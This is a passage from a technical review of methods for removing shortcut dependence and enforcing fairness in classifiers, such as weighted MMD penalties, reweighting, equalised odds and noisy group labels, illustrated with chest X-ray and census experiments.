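| Sliced (conditional) MMD | 0.71 (0.024) | 0.73 (0.050) |
| Unweighted MMD | 0.70 (0.013) | 0.75 (0.033) |
| Weighted loss, no MMD | 0.69 (0.019) | 0.86 (0.010) |
| Plain network | 0.62 (0.066) | 0.71 (0.063) |
| Risk extrapolation | 0.57 (0.036) | 0.60 (0.038) |

Risk extrapolation is a method by Krueger and colleagues that penalises differences in loss between groups, here without weights.

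Under shift, weighting the loss raised the score from 0.62 to 0.69, and adding the weighted penalty raised it to 0.75. Without shift, the penalty lowered the score only from 0.86 to 0.85.

The best method still relied on sex. AUROC depends only on how the model's scores are distributed among ill patients and among healthy ones, so a model that satisfied equalised odds would have the same AUROC in both tests. The best method's AUROC fell by 0.10. With the sliced penalty, it fell by only 0.02, which is closer to invariance, but the model performed worse.

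The plain network probably hadn't trained properly. It scored 0.71 without shift, whereas a rule that only identified the patient's sex would score 0.86 if the skew is as this paper describes it. A network that exploits the shortcut should do at least as well as that rule. The plain network's large standard error also suggests instability.

### Weighted and sliced penalties compared again

Makar and D'Amour repeated the comparison in 2023 with more test populations and with fairness as the aim. They selected 21,232 CheXpert studies of patients with either pneumonia or no abnormal findings. In the training data, 90% of the ill patients were women and 90% of the healthy patients were men. Across the six test populations, these shares ranged from 10% to 95%.

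The plain network performed best of the four on data like its training set, but it got worse quickly as the association between sex and disease weakened and then reversed. The unweighted penalty reversed the dependence on sex, much like the earlier rule that flags 30% of each sex. The sliced penalty left some of the original dependence. The weighted penalty did worse than the sliced one on data like the training set, but better on the populations least like it.

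The weighted penalty also came closer to equalised odds than the sliced penalty, even though the sliced penalty targets it directly. With the sliced penalty, the MMD on the training data poorly predicted the MMD on new patients, while the two agreed better with the weighted penalty. Makar and D'Amour therefore advise comparing the sliced MMD on training and validation data, and preferring the weighted penalty if they differ a lot. But if the groups are so unequal that the weights vary widely, the weighted penalty can be the unstable one.

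The evidence for this ranking is limited. The study involved 30 trained networks, one for each combination of method and settings. The reported uncertainty comes from resampling the test patients, so it does not include differences between training runs.

On data like its training set, the plain network scored well below the weighted penalty in the 2022 paper but above it in the 2023 paper. The 2023 result fits the theory better, because using sex improves predictions as long as the association lasts. Training time may explain the difference, since the networks trained for 10 passes through the data in 2022 and 50 in 2023. The papers also describe the skew differently, but this matters little for the weights, because the effective sample size per 1,000 patients is 429 under the first description and 401 under the second.

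### Tests by another group

The closest work to an independent replication is *Benchmarking Dependence Measures to Prevent Shortcut Learning in Medical Imaging* (2024), by Müller, Fay and colleagues in Tübingen. They also used CheXpert with sex as the nuisance attribute, but their label was pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. The label matched the sex in 95% of the training images, and one of the test sets reversed this pattern. On validation images with the same skew as the training data, the plain network had an AUROC of 98.5%, higher than any of the penalised networks, which supports the 2023 result. On the reversed data, its AUROC was 45.8%. Oversampling the rare combinations of sex and diagnosis, which has much the same effect as weighting them, raised this to 79.8% without any penalty.

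Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, tested oversampling and penalties both separately and together. Most of their methods split the representation into a disease block and a sex block and penalise dependence between the two. The adversarial method instead uses a single shared representation. The table gives the AUROC on reversed data, and the accuracy with which a simple classifier recovered sex from the features used for diagnosis, where 50% is equivalent to guessing:

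| Penalty | AUROC, original data | AUROC, oversampled data | Sex recovered, original data | Sex recovered, oversampled data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 84% | 85% | 67% |
| Adversary | 64% | 72% | 69% | 61% |
| Distance correlation | 49% | 85% | 76% | 54% |
| Mutual information | 85% | 84% | 52% | 50% |
| MMD | 49% | 77% | 82% | 60% |

The results for distance correlation fit the argument for weighting first. The penalty barely helped on the original data, but on the oversampled data it removed most of the information about sex. Even so, the diagnosis was hardly better than with oversampling alone (85% against 84%, with standard deviations of 4 and 5 points). On eye scans with an artificial nuisance pattern, the combination reached 98%, against 90% for oversampling alone.

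The poor results for MMD are not evidence against the weighted penalty of Makar and colleagues, which compares the distributions for women and men. The MMD in these results instead measures the distance between the distributions of the disease block and the sex block. If the two blocks were identical for every patient, this distance would be zero even though each block determined the other.

The mutual-information penalty was an exception and worked just as well without oversampling. Making the two blocks exactly independent on such skewed data would have destroyed information about disease or sex. The network probably removed only the dependence that did not come from the label, because removing the rest would have increased the prediction losses. This penalty needs a second network to estimate the mutual information, and training took 52 minutes, compared with 3 minutes for distance correlation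 with oversampling.

### When weights lose their effect

Weights can stop mattering if training continues for long enough. A flexible network can fit every training example exactly, and once an error is zero, multiplying it by a weight of 6.6 changes nothing. In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) prove that the weights do not affect the final model when a linear model with more parameters than examples is trained on squared loss, provided the training inputs are linearly independent. Each step of gradient descent changes the parameters by a combination of those inputs. Only one model that such steps can reach fits every example, and training ends at that model.

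They prove a similar result for very wide neural networks, and illustrate the linear case with six images of handwritten digits, five of a 0 and one of a 1. Ordinary training and two reweighting methods all ended at the same model. A penalty on the size of the parameters prevents this only if it is strong enough to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data.

The proof applies to methods that only change how much each example's loss counts. An MMD penalty compares the representations of different examples, so it can still change a model that fits every label. This is another reason to combine weights with a penalty. Short training may also explain why oversampling alone did so well in Tübingen, where the CheXpert network converged after two passes through the data.

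### When balancing removes the wrong dependence

Weighting makes Y and V independent, but the input can still contain other shortcuts. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) show in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* that training on data balanced with the same weights gives the best risk-invariant model if the original data meet two conditions: X\* is independent of V given Y, and the rest of the input is independent of both Y and X\* given V. The X-ray graph satisfies both.

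They tested the conditions on handwritten digits, where the task was to tell low digits from high ones and V determined the colour of a noisy strip across the top. They also used product reviews, with helpfulness as Y and a meaningless suffix on common words as V. The models were tested on data in which Y and V were unrelated:

| Data | Training set | Accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
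| Digits | Original | 72% | 38% |
| Digits | Balanced | 88% | 84% |
| Digits with a second nuisance attribute | Balanced | 65% | 56% |
| Digits where Y also affects the colour | Balanced | 67% | 0% |
| Reviews | Balanced by label only | 56% | 9% |
| Reviews | Balanced | 58% | 40% |

Balancing worked well on the digits that met both conditions. In the third row, a green cross in one corner was also associated with the label. Balancing Y against the colour did not remove that association, so the network could still use the cross. Adding a conditional MMD penalty for the colour reduced accuracy on the worst group to chance. Schrouff and colleagues suggest that the penalty made the network rely entirely on the cross.

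They suspect a similar problem in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which blond hair is much more common among women. Balancing the data raised accuracy on the worst combination of hair colour and gender from 31% to 67%. A conditional penalty on the original data reduced the equalised-odds gap to 0.001, but accuracy on the worst group was only 15%. Because the gap was so small, the model must have done about equally badly on people of the other gender with the same hair colour. One way to handle multiple shortcuts, used by Zheng and Makar (2022) in *Causally Motivated Multi-Shortcut Identification and Removal*, is to identify which of a large set of recorded attributes are shortcuts and then train a model that is robust to those.

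In the fourth row of the table, one of the two colours appears only when Y and V are both 0, so the colour still gives information about the digit after balancing. Here a conditional penalty did markedly improve accuracy on the worst group.

Schrouff and colleagues show that Makar and colleagues' results do not generally extend beyond anti-causal data, even if the association between Y and V is purely spurious. Makar and colleagues say that this condition is enough. In causal data such as the reviews, X\* affects Y, so weighting by Y also changes the distribution of X\*.

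In the earlier example of helpful reviews, when product type was the common cause of helpfulness and sentiment, half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones were detailed. Balancing gives helpful positive and unhelpful negative reviews a weight of 0.81, and the rest a weight of 1.32. After weighting, 45% of positive reviews and 55% of negative ones are detailed. An unconditional penalty on the balanced data would therefore penalise the rule that flags every detailed review.

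Schrouff and colleagues saw this conflict when they added an unconditional penalty to the review model. On the original data, a medium or strong penalty made accuracy almost constant across populations with different associations between Y and V. On the balanced data, a medium penalty made accuracy vary more, and at similar penalty strengths the models were less accurate overall.

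## When does removing the dependence cost accuracy?

Demographic parity rules out a perfect diagnosis whenever women and men have different rates of disease. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, showed that if a yes-or-no classifier satisfies parity, its error rates on the two groups add up to at least the difference between the groups' base rates.

### The base-rate bound

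Suppose a share p of a group is ill and the classifier flags a share q. The difference q − p equals the share of the group it flags wrongly minus the share it misses. The error rate is the sum of those two shares, so it is at least |q − p|. Under parity, q is the same for women and men, so

women's error rate + men's error rate ≥ |p(women) − q| + |q − p(men)| ≥ |p(women) − p(men)|

On the X-ray table, the base rates are 79.4% for women and 4.5% for men. If a rule flags the same share of each sex, its error rates for women and men must add up to at least 74.9%, so at least one of them is above 37%. The rule that flags 30% of each sex reaches the 74.9% minimum, with error rates of 49.4% for women and 25.5% for men.

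The bound applies to the sum of the error rates for men and women, not to the overall error rate. The most accurate rule that satisfies parity on this table diagnoses every man correctly and flags only 4.5% of women, all of whom are ill. It misdiagnoses 25% of patients overall but 75% of women. If women made up 3% of patients instead of 34%, the overall error rate would be about 2%, and the harm to women would be easy to overlook.

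Equalised odds has no such bound, because a perfect classifier satisfies it whatever the base rates are. Enforcing it can still reduce accuracy when the classifier is imperfect.

If the groups' flag rates differ by a gap g, the same argument gives a weaker bound, the difference in base rates minus g. Zhao and Gordon tested this on the Adult census data, where 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women have high incomes. They trained a network against an adversary that tried to recover gender:

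| Adversary's weight | Overall error | Sum of the groups' errors | Parity gap | Lower bound on the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 27.5% | 18.9% | 0.8% |
| 1 | 16.2% | 28.6% | 11.3% | 8.4% |
| 5 | 16.6% | 29.5% | 3.2% | 16.5% |
| 50 | 20.1% | 36.0% | 2.8% | 16.9% |

The sum is always well above the bound, because census data don't predict income perfectly even without a penalty. The bound is therefore a poor guide to how much accuracy is lost by adding the penalty. A penalty weight of 5 removed most of the parity gap and added only 0.9 percentage points to the overall error. Raising the weight to 50 added another 3.5 points and hardly reduced the gap further.

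Zhao and Gordon suggest weighting the training examples to balance the base rates. Makar and colleagues' weights do this, so the bound is zero in the reweighted population.

### Hospitals instead of groups

The same arithmetic applies to a representation that has the same distribution in two hospitals. Suppose 30% of patients at the first hospital have pneumonia and 5% at the second, and a classifier built on the representation makes no errors at the first. It flags 30% of patients there, so it also flags 30% at the second, where it misclassifies at least 25% of patients.

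*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) gives a bound of this kind on the combined error in both domains, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence to measure how far apart the label distributions are. According to *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020), a classifier with an invariant representation and no errors in the source domain has a target error of more than half that divergence. For the two hospitals, this guarantees only that the error is above about 4%, so the simple count gives a much stronger bound here.

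In Johansson and colleagues' two-coordinate example, matching the domains failed because they did not overlap. Matching also fails when the domains have different base rates, even if they overlap completely.

### Which compromises are possible?

Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning*, study the full tradeoff between accuracy and independence. They describe each representation by two numbers, its information about Y and its information about V, and ask which pairs are achievable. For classification, their main analysis assumes that X determines both Y and V, so any loss comes from the representation, not from an uninformative input.

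Under that assumption, we can calculate the main points for the X-ray table, in bits:

| Representation | Information about disease | Information about sex |
|---|---|---|
| The whole image | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| The correct diagnosis only | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| The best one independent of sex | 0.19 | 0 |

Any representation that determines the diagnosis contains at least 0.46 bits of information about sex, because the diagnosis itself contains that much. The best representation independent of sex sorts patients into three categories, each containing the same share of all women as of all men. One category has only ill patients (4.5% of each sex), one has only healthy patients (21%), and the third mixes ill women with healthy men (75%).

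Zhao and colleagues prove that the achievable region is convex, because one can choose at random between two representations for each patient. Mixing the last two representations in the table equally gives 0.54 bits of information about disease and 0.23 about sex. They derive the exact frontier for regression, where they use explained variance instead of information. For classification, they establish only part of the achievable region, but this is enough to show that an existing method could be improved. The analysis assumes unlimited data.

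The frontier describes unconditional independence only, so the 0.46 bits about sex count against the correct diagnosis.

### Accuracy in which population?

Suppose the only thing a model can learn from the lungs is whether they show a sign that appears in 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones, whatever their sex. One rule flags everyone with the sign, which satisfies equalised odds. The other flags only women with the sign. Their error rates are:

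| Rule | Training data | Sex and disease unrelated | Association reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everyone with the sign | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Flag only women with the sign | 6.4% | 23.2% | 33.6% |

In the training data, a man with the sign has only a 30% chance of being ill, so ignoring the sign in men is the most accurate policy. Enforcing equalised odds therefore lowers accuracy by 3.6 percentage points in that data, but raises it by 13 points in the population where sex and disease are unrelated.

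Several claims that fairness need not reduce accuracy rely on a change of population like this one. In *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019) consider equal opportunity, the half of equalised odds that requires equal miss rates. They attribute the trade-off to noisier measurements of a disadvantaged group, which make its positive and negative cases harder to separate.

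Suppose test scores have a standard deviation of 1, and half of each group is qualified. Qualified people average 4 in both groups, but unqualified people average 1 in the first group and 2 in the second. The best thresholds are 2.5 and 3, with error rates of 6.7% and 15.9%. Lowering the second group's threshold to 2.5 makes its miss rate equal to the first's, but raises its error rate to 18.8%. If unqualified people in the second group also averaged 1, 2.5 would be the best threshold for both groups, and their miss rates would be equal without any loss of accuracy.

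Dutta and colleagues prove that such "ideal" distributions always exist for a fair classifier that is suboptimal on the given data. This result is weak on its own, because an ideal distribution can exist without describing any real population. It also doesn't contradict Zhao and Gordon, who studied parity under different base rates. Dutta and colleagues' main analysis assumes equal base rates and correct labels. Their more practical result is a condition under which collecting more measurements separates the cases better and so reduces the trade-off in the real data.

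Anthis and Veitch specify the target population more precisely. Their Theorem 1 takes the counterfactually fair predictor with the lowest loss on biased training data and states that it also has the lowest loss of any predictor in a population without selection, in either of two cases:

- The association between Y and V comes from selection on the label, and the share of positive labels is the same in both populations.
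- The association comes from selection on predictors.

The theorem assumes a purely spurious association, no common cause of V and the other variables, and a loss that rewards accurate probabilities. A counterfactually fair predictor uses only X\*, so the best one is the probability of Y given X\*. Without selection, V's effects on the input add no information about Y beyond X\*, so this probability is also the best prediction in the target population. The probability is the same in both populations if selection is on predictors. If selection is on the label, the distribution of X\* given Y is the same in both, and by Bayes' rule the probability is too, provided the share of positive labels is unchanged.

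That last condition is hard to meet. A patient with the lung sign has a 79% chance of being ill when 30% of patients are ill, but only a 32% chance when 5% are. Selection on the label usually changes the share of patients who are ill, as it did when Makar and D'Amour left healthy women out of their training set.

Anthis and Veitch compared accuracy on their versions of the Adult data:

| Bias in training data | Ordinary, biased data | Fair, biased data | Ordinary, unbiased target | Fair, unbiased target |
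|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | 82.8% | 77.0% | 80.3% | 82.0% |
| Selection on the label | 87.7% | 86.1% | 85.7% | 86.6% |
| Selection on predictors | 86.6% | 86.6% | 87.0% | 87.0% |

In the first two rows, the fair predictor is the less accurate one on the biased data and the more accurate one on the target. The theorem doesn't cover measurement error, because the training data lack the true labels. In that case, a model trained on the target itself reached 86.7% accuracy, compared with 82.0% for the fair predictor.

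We cannot determine from the data which population matters. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, define the fairest model as the one that performs best on a possibly hypothetical dataset with all unfair causal pathways removed. They leave it to a domain expert to decide which pathways are unfair.

### Is fair representation learning futile?

Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, argue that making a representation independent of V is futile if the aim is performance and the test data come from the same population as the training data. They define two properties:

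- **Effective.** On the training data, an ordinary representation would contain information about V, and the fair one contains none.
- **Harmless.** On the test data, the fair representation contains as much information about Y as the whole input does.

The proof divides the input into X\* and a part caused by V, and defines data as biased if the second part helps to predict Y once X\* is known. Ordinary training ignores useless information, so it encodes V only if the training data are biased. Otherwise, a fair representation can't be effective. A fair representation can use only X\*, so it is harmless only if the test data are unbiased. If both datasets come from one population, it therefore can't be both effective and harmless.

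Both steps fail on the X-ray table. If X\* reveals the diagnosis exactly, the data are unbiased by this definition, and ordinary training could learn a representation that contains only the diagnosis. That representation still contains 0.46 bits of information about sex, because the base rates differ. The second step fails because a fair representation can use more than X\*. The rule that flags 30% of each sex is independent of sex, but it has to use sex to flag 30% of each.

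Most of the conclusion still follows from a shorter argument. Suppose φ(X) is independent of V and contains as much information about Y as X does. We can then compute the probability of Y given X from φ(X), so this probability is also independent of V. With unlimited data, ordinary training would learn the same probability, and its predictions would satisfy parity without a penalty. A penalty could still remove extra information about V from the representation, but this would matter only to someone who used the representation for another purpose.

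With limited data, the penalty can still help, as it did in Makar and colleagues' experiment where bird type and background were unrelated. Jones and colleagues accept that this can happen but doubt that it matters for large models trained on large datasets.

Jones and colleagues trained 660 models on chest X-rays, skin images and eye scans, covering 11 combinations of dataset and attribute. In every combination, when the test data matched the training data, an adversarial penalty lowered accuracy or left it about the same for both groups.

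They then biased the training data against one group and tested on unaltered data. The penalty helped when the bias came from blurred images, but only if the attribute was easy to recognise. It helped little when the bias came from wrong labels or from leaving patients out. Leaving patients out changes the base rates, and an unweighted parity penalty then conflicts with predicting the diagnosis.

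Jones and Glocker report that a network's ability to recognise the attribute varied widely, from a score of 0.64 for sex in eye scans to 0.99 for sex in one set of chest X-rays. When the attribute was hard to recognise, the penalty substantially reduced accuracy for both groups, possibly because the features that revealed the attribute also revealed the disease.

### Models that fit every training example

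Even if an accurate model that ignores V exists, training may not find it. Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022), in *Malign Overfitting*, study models that interpolate, meaning that they fit every training example. In their setting, the label is +1 or −1 and each input is

label × core signal + label × θ × spurious signal + random noise

The core signal has the same relation to the label everywhere, but θ varies between data sources, such as hospitals. A linear classifier trains on two sources. Its robust error is its highest error rate across all values of θ between −1 and 1. The inputs are noisy, but all the labels are correct.

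Wald and colleagues prove that, for some signal strengths and input sizes, any method that fits all the training examples with a given positive margin will, with 99% probability, have a robust error of at least 50%. In the same settings, a method that doesn't have to fit every example can make the robust error as small as desired.

With enough dimensions, a learned classifier is in effect a weighted sum of the training examples. Suppose θ is 1 in the first source and 0 in the second. Then only examples from the first source contain the spurious signal, and the classifier ignores it only if the weights on those examples add up to about zero. But to fit all of those examples with a margin, their weights must add up to a clearly positive number. Some classifiers fit every example and ignore the spurious signal, but the data don't contain enough information to identify one.

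This result is broader than Zhai and colleagues' finding that example weights lose their effect. A penalty can change which interpolating model training reaches, but in these settings no interpolating model that a method could learn is robust. In a simulation with 900 training examples, Wald and colleagues tested five methods, including an MMD penalty. All five improved robustness when the inputs had few dimensions. As the number of dimensions grew, the methods began to interpolate and did no better than ordinary training.

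The solution first trains a separate classifier for each source on half of the data. It then uses the other half to choose two weights for combining the classifiers, while requiring the average score of positive examples to be the same for both sources. With only two weights, this second stage cannot fit every example.

They also tried a version of this method on the bird photographs, penalising the difference in miss rates between backgrounds. In a single-stage model, the penalty stopped working at about 1,000 features, when the model began to interpolate. In the two-stage model, it reduced the difference by an average of 20%, regardless of the number of features.

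The proof covers only linear classifiers and particular signal strengths. Wald and colleagues expect the result to extend to non-linear models but have not proved this. If it does, a penalty can work only if the model makes some errors on the training data or the penalty is applied to data held back from the first stage.

### Decisions that are worse on every goal

When a model's output decides who gets something, its consequences matter more than its accuracy. In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) study a college with limited places that values both graduates and diversity. They prove that policies constrained by common causal definitions of fairness are almost always strongly Pareto dominated. That is, there is another policy that everyone who values academic preparation and diversity would prefer, whatever weight they give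 each. Technically, "almost always" means that the exceptions are negligible among all possible distributions of applicants.

One of these definitions is counterfactual equalised odds, which requires equal admission rates across groups among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and likewise among those who would not. Suppose there are 100 places and two groups of 100 applicants. High scorers have a 90% chance of graduating and low scorers 50%. The first group has 80 high scorers and the second has 20. The policy that satisfies the constraint and produces the most graduates admits approximately:

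| | High scorers | Low scorers |
|---|---|---|
| First group | 48 of 80 | 4 of 20 |
| Second group | 20 of 20 | 28 of 80 |

In each group, this policy admits about 55% of the applicants who would graduate and 38% of those who would not. But it admits 4 low scorers from the first group while rejecting 32 high scorers from the same group. Replacing those 4 with 3 of the rejected high scorers and 1 more applicant from the second group would raise the expected number of graduates from 77.2 to 78.4 and admit 49 students from the second group instead of 48.

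Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that one prominent definition of fairness can be satisfied only by admitting every applicant with the same probability, regardless of group or qualifications.

Anthis and Veitch's change of population doesn't affect this result, because the college here already knows each applicant's true chance of graduating. But the result assumes that everyone who attends counts the same way towards the two goals, and that the college is allowed to use group membership in its decisions, which the law may forbid.

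It also compares policies only by their outcomes. Card and Smith (2020), in *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, find this a powerful basis for criticising fairness definitions, but acknowledge difficulties with uncertainty, subjective values and adding up benefits to different people. Someone who believes equally promising applicants are owed equal chances could still prefer the constrained policy, because equal treatment is not one of the two goals in the comparison.

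## What labels does each approach need, and what if they are missing or wrong?

Most methods that penalise dependence on V need V for every training example but not for new cases. They differ more in which combinations of V and other variables the training data must contain:

| Approach | Y in training | V in training | V for new cases | Must V be discrete? | What must occur in the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
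| Demographic parity penalty | For the prediction loss only | Yes | Usually not | No, with HSIC | Every value of V |
| Equalised odds penalty | Yes | Yes | No | No, with CIRCE | Every value of V with every value of Y |
| Weighted penalty | Yes | Yes | No | No, with HSIC and learned weights | Every value of V with every value of Y |
| Treatment balancing | Yes, under the treatment received | Yes | The user chooses it | Yes, with one head per treatment | Every treatment for every kind of patient |
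| Unsupervised disentanglement | No | Only to find the latent variable for V | No | No | Every combination of factors, about as often as independence implies |
| Environment-based methods | Yes | No, but they need an environment label | No | Environments must be | A different association between V and Y in each environment |

A parity penalty does not use Y, so it can include X-rays with a recorded sex but no diagnosis. Equalised odds and the weights need both labels for the same patient. Unsupervised disentanglement needs neither during training, but the impossibility theorem implies that it may never produce a latent variable for V.

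Many existing methods are more restrictive than the table suggests. Of the seven earlier fairness methods that *FairSplit* compares, five handle only two-valued attributes, and the other two were tested on no more than two groups in their own papers.

### If the data contain no men with pneumonia

Suppose the X-ray data had not included the 30 men with pneumonia. One model flags everyone with pneumonia, and another flags only women with pneumonia. Both models make the same, correct predictions for the remaining 970 patients, so any loss or penalty on those predictions is the same for both. However, the second model would miss every man with pneumonia among later patients.

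The equalised-odds penalty has no ill men to compare with the ill women, so it can only compare healthy patients, and neither model flags any of them. Calculating the weight for ill men would require dividing by zero. Applying the weights to the other three groups leaves 28% of women and no men ill, so an unconditional penalty on the weighted data would again penalise a perfect diagnosis.

Zheng and Makar note that no learning method can generalise to a missing group without strong assumptions or more data, and suggest checking for overlap first.

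### If some of the sex labels are wrong

Now restore the 30 men and suppose that a random 10% of patients have the wrong sex on record:

| | Recorded as women | Recorded as men |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 246, including 3 men | 54, including 27 women |
| Healthy | 126, including 63 men | 574, including 7 women |

The errors do the most damage in the rare groups. Half of the 54 ill patients recorded as men are women, and the weights count each of the 54 about 3.5 times. After weighting, women make up 68% of the ill and 19% of the healthy, although the two shares should be equal. The rule that flags every woman is then wrong for 23% of the weighted patients, compared with 44% under the correct weights. Declaring everyone healthy is wrong for 30%, so the weighted loss still favours the shortcut.

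No other positive weights based on the recorded labels would solve this. Men should make up 66% of the weighted ill patients, but only half of the ill patients recorded as men are actually men, so no such weights can raise their share above 50%.

A conditional penalty copes better with random errors. Lamy, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Noise-tolerant fair classification*, prove that

recorded gap = true gap × (1 − share of recorded women who are men − share of recorded men who are women)

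Among the ill, the recorded gap is 1 − 0.01 − 0.50 = 0.49 times the true gap. If a rule flags 90% of ill women and 50% of ill men, the true gap is 40 points, but the recorded gap is only about 19.5. Keeping the true gap below 5 points therefore requires a recorded gap below 2.4. A recorded gap of zero still means a true gap of zero. MMD² shrinks to 0.49² ≈ 0.24 of its true value, so α must be about four times as large to have the same effect.

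Because of this result, a hospital can deliberately add errors to protect patients' privacy. If it flips each sex label with 10% probability before sharing the data, a recorded label can change anyone's odds about the patient's true sex by a factor of at most 9. Researchers who know the flip rate can still train a fair model.

### Methods that correct for errors

Celis, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Classification with Noisy Protected Attributes*, use known flip rates to estimate the true rates for each group. In the example above, the rule flags about 220 ill patients recorded as women and 38 recorded as men. With a flip rate of 10%, the estimated number of flagged women is

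(0.9 × 220.2 − 0.1 × 37.8) / 0.8 = 243

This is 90% of the 270 ill women, the true rate. Celis and colleagues apply their fairness constraint to such corrected rates. Their method also works for attributes with more than two values. They prove that, with enough data, the resulting classifier is very likely to fit the training data at least as well as the best fair classifier and to fall only slightly short of the required fairness. Each group's labels must be right more than half the time. If the assumed flip rates are wrong, the fairness guarantee weakens in proportion to the error.

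They tested the method on the Adult census data after recording 30% of women as men and 10% of men as women. The fairness measure was the lower group's rate of positive predictions divided by the higher group's, so 1 means parity:

| Method | Accuracy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 80% | 0.31 |
| Constraint on the recorded labels | 76% | 0.68 |
| Corrected constraint | 76% | 0.85 |

The ratios varied widely between runs. Celis and colleagues also measured them using noisy labels in the test data, so the table doesn't directly show how fair the models were to the true groups.

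*Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2020) bounds the harm from ignoring the errors. If a model satisfies a constraint on a recorded group, it can violate the constraint on the true group by at most the total variation distance between the two groups. This distance is the largest difference between any event's probability in one group and its probability in the other. When errors leave the group's size unchanged, the distance is no more than the error rate. In the X-ray table, the errors raise the number of people recorded as women from 340 to 372, and 18% of those 372 are men. The limit for women is therefore 18 percentage points, although the error rate is only 10%.

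They also propose two ways to satisfy the constraint on the true groups. The first requires the constraint to hold for every population within a given distance of the recorded group, which can be overly cautious. The second uses a small extra dataset with both true and recorded groups, and requires the constraint to hold for every assignment of people to true groups that fits those data. The recorded group can be a different kind of attribute from the true one. Country of residence, for example, could stand in for the language someone speaks at home. Celis and colleagues object that the second method's theoretical guarantee applies only on average to a randomised classifier, and that the practical algorithm doesn't share it.

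A 2026 experiment in *FairSplit* shows how quickly an uncorrected penalty can fail. The method penalises the HSIC between V and the part of the representation used for prediction:

| Attribute labels in training | Parity gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| No penalty | 52.8 |
| All correct | 18.3 |
| 10% flipped | 28.3 |
| 30% flipped | 53.1 |
| 30% missing | 28.0 |
| 70% missing | 46.5 |

Flipping 30% of the labels removed the penalty's whole benefit, while leaving 30% missing did about as much harm as flipping 10%. Leaving doubtful labels blank may therefore be safer than guessing them. The penalty weight may explain part of the failure, because with two groups of equal size, flipping 30% of the labels reduces HSIC to 16% of its true value, so the same weight gives a weaker penalty.

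### Proxies for a missing attribute

When nobody recorded V, developers often predict it from other data, such as a person's name or address. The prediction errors then depend on the same information that the model uses, so they are not random. For example, four neighbourhoods might have 100 people each, of whom 95%, 55%, 45% and 5% belong to an ethnic minority. A proxy that assigns everyone to their neighbourhood's larger group would classify everyone in the first two neighbourhoods as minority and everyone in the other two as majority, and would be right for 75% of people.

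A lender that accepts everyone in the first and third neighbourhoods accepts half of each proxy group, which satisfies parity on the proxy. But it accepts 140 of the 200 minority residents and only 60 of the 200 others. If it accepted the first and fourth neighbourhoods instead, it would satisfy parity on both the proxy and the true groups. The proxy's error rate is the same in both cases, so we can't use it to determine which policy is fair.

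*Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves that a prediction can be independent of the most likely value of V given X and still depend on V. Its simulations also showed unfairness that a proxy could not remove. Wang, Yin and colleagues warn in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) that weak proxies can make a model look less or more biased than it is.

### Choosing among many attributes

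Having too many recorded attributes can also be a problem, because each one makes overlap harder to satisfy. For example, twelve two-valued attributes and a two-valued label have 8,192 combinations. Zheng and Makar reduce the number of attributes by keeping only those that are associated with Y and affect the image. Their method assumes an anti-causal task in which the shortcut attributes and Y do not cause one another.

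The first step drops any attribute that is independent of Y given all the other attributes. The second keeps an attribute only if the image still contains information about it once Y and the other attributes are known. Tests of conditional independence work badly on raw images, so Zheng and Makar train a network to predict all the attributes from the image, then run the tests on its predictions for separate data.

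The final step trains the model with weights and a weighted HSIC penalty for the chosen attributes. To find weights for any type of attribute, the method shuffles Y among the training examples, which breaks its association with V, and trains a classifier to distinguish shuffled pairs of Y and V from real ones. Each example's weight is the classifier's estimated odds that its pair was shuffled.

The experiment on the bird photographs included two true shortcuts, the background and a pattern of small black patches, and ten other attributes that affected the label but not the image. The method found both shortcuts in all 10 runs, but in only one run when the tests used the raw images. The full method also did best when both associations were reversed, ahead of a version that used all twelve attributes.

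On eye scans with one known artificial shortcut, Zheng and Makar's approach had an AUROC of 0.72 when the association was reversed, compared with 0.69 for ordinary training. They say it "vastly outperforms" the others there, but the difference is only about one standard error.

They caution against using the selection step for fairness, because people may want to protect a particular attribute whether or not a test selects it.

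### Hospitals instead of attributes

An environment label records where an example came from, such as which hospital supplied an X-ray. Environment-based methods use differences between hospitals to find which signals are unstable. The prediction should not necessarily be independent of the hospital, because one hospital may have more pneumonia than another.

Suppose 30% of patients at two equally large hospitals have pneumonia, and nobody recorded their sex. A lung sign appears in 80% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones at both hospitals. Women make up 90% of the ill and 10% of the healthy at hospital A, but 70% and 30% at hospital B. Two simple rules then have these error rates:

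| Rule | Hospital A | Hospital B | Both together | New hospital with A's pattern reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everyone with the sign | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Flag every woman | 10% | 30% | 20% | 90% |

On the pooled data the rules look equally good. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) looks for a representation on which the same classifier is optimal in every environment, which here means at each hospital. The sign meets this condition because a patient with it has a 63% chance of being ill at either hospital. Sex does not, because a woman has a 79% chance of being ill at A and a 50% chance at B. For a yes-or-no label Y, the condition is Y ⊥ E | φ(X), where E is the environment and φ(X) is the representation. This has the same form as sufficiency, with E in place of V, so it does not penalise the representation's dependence on V.

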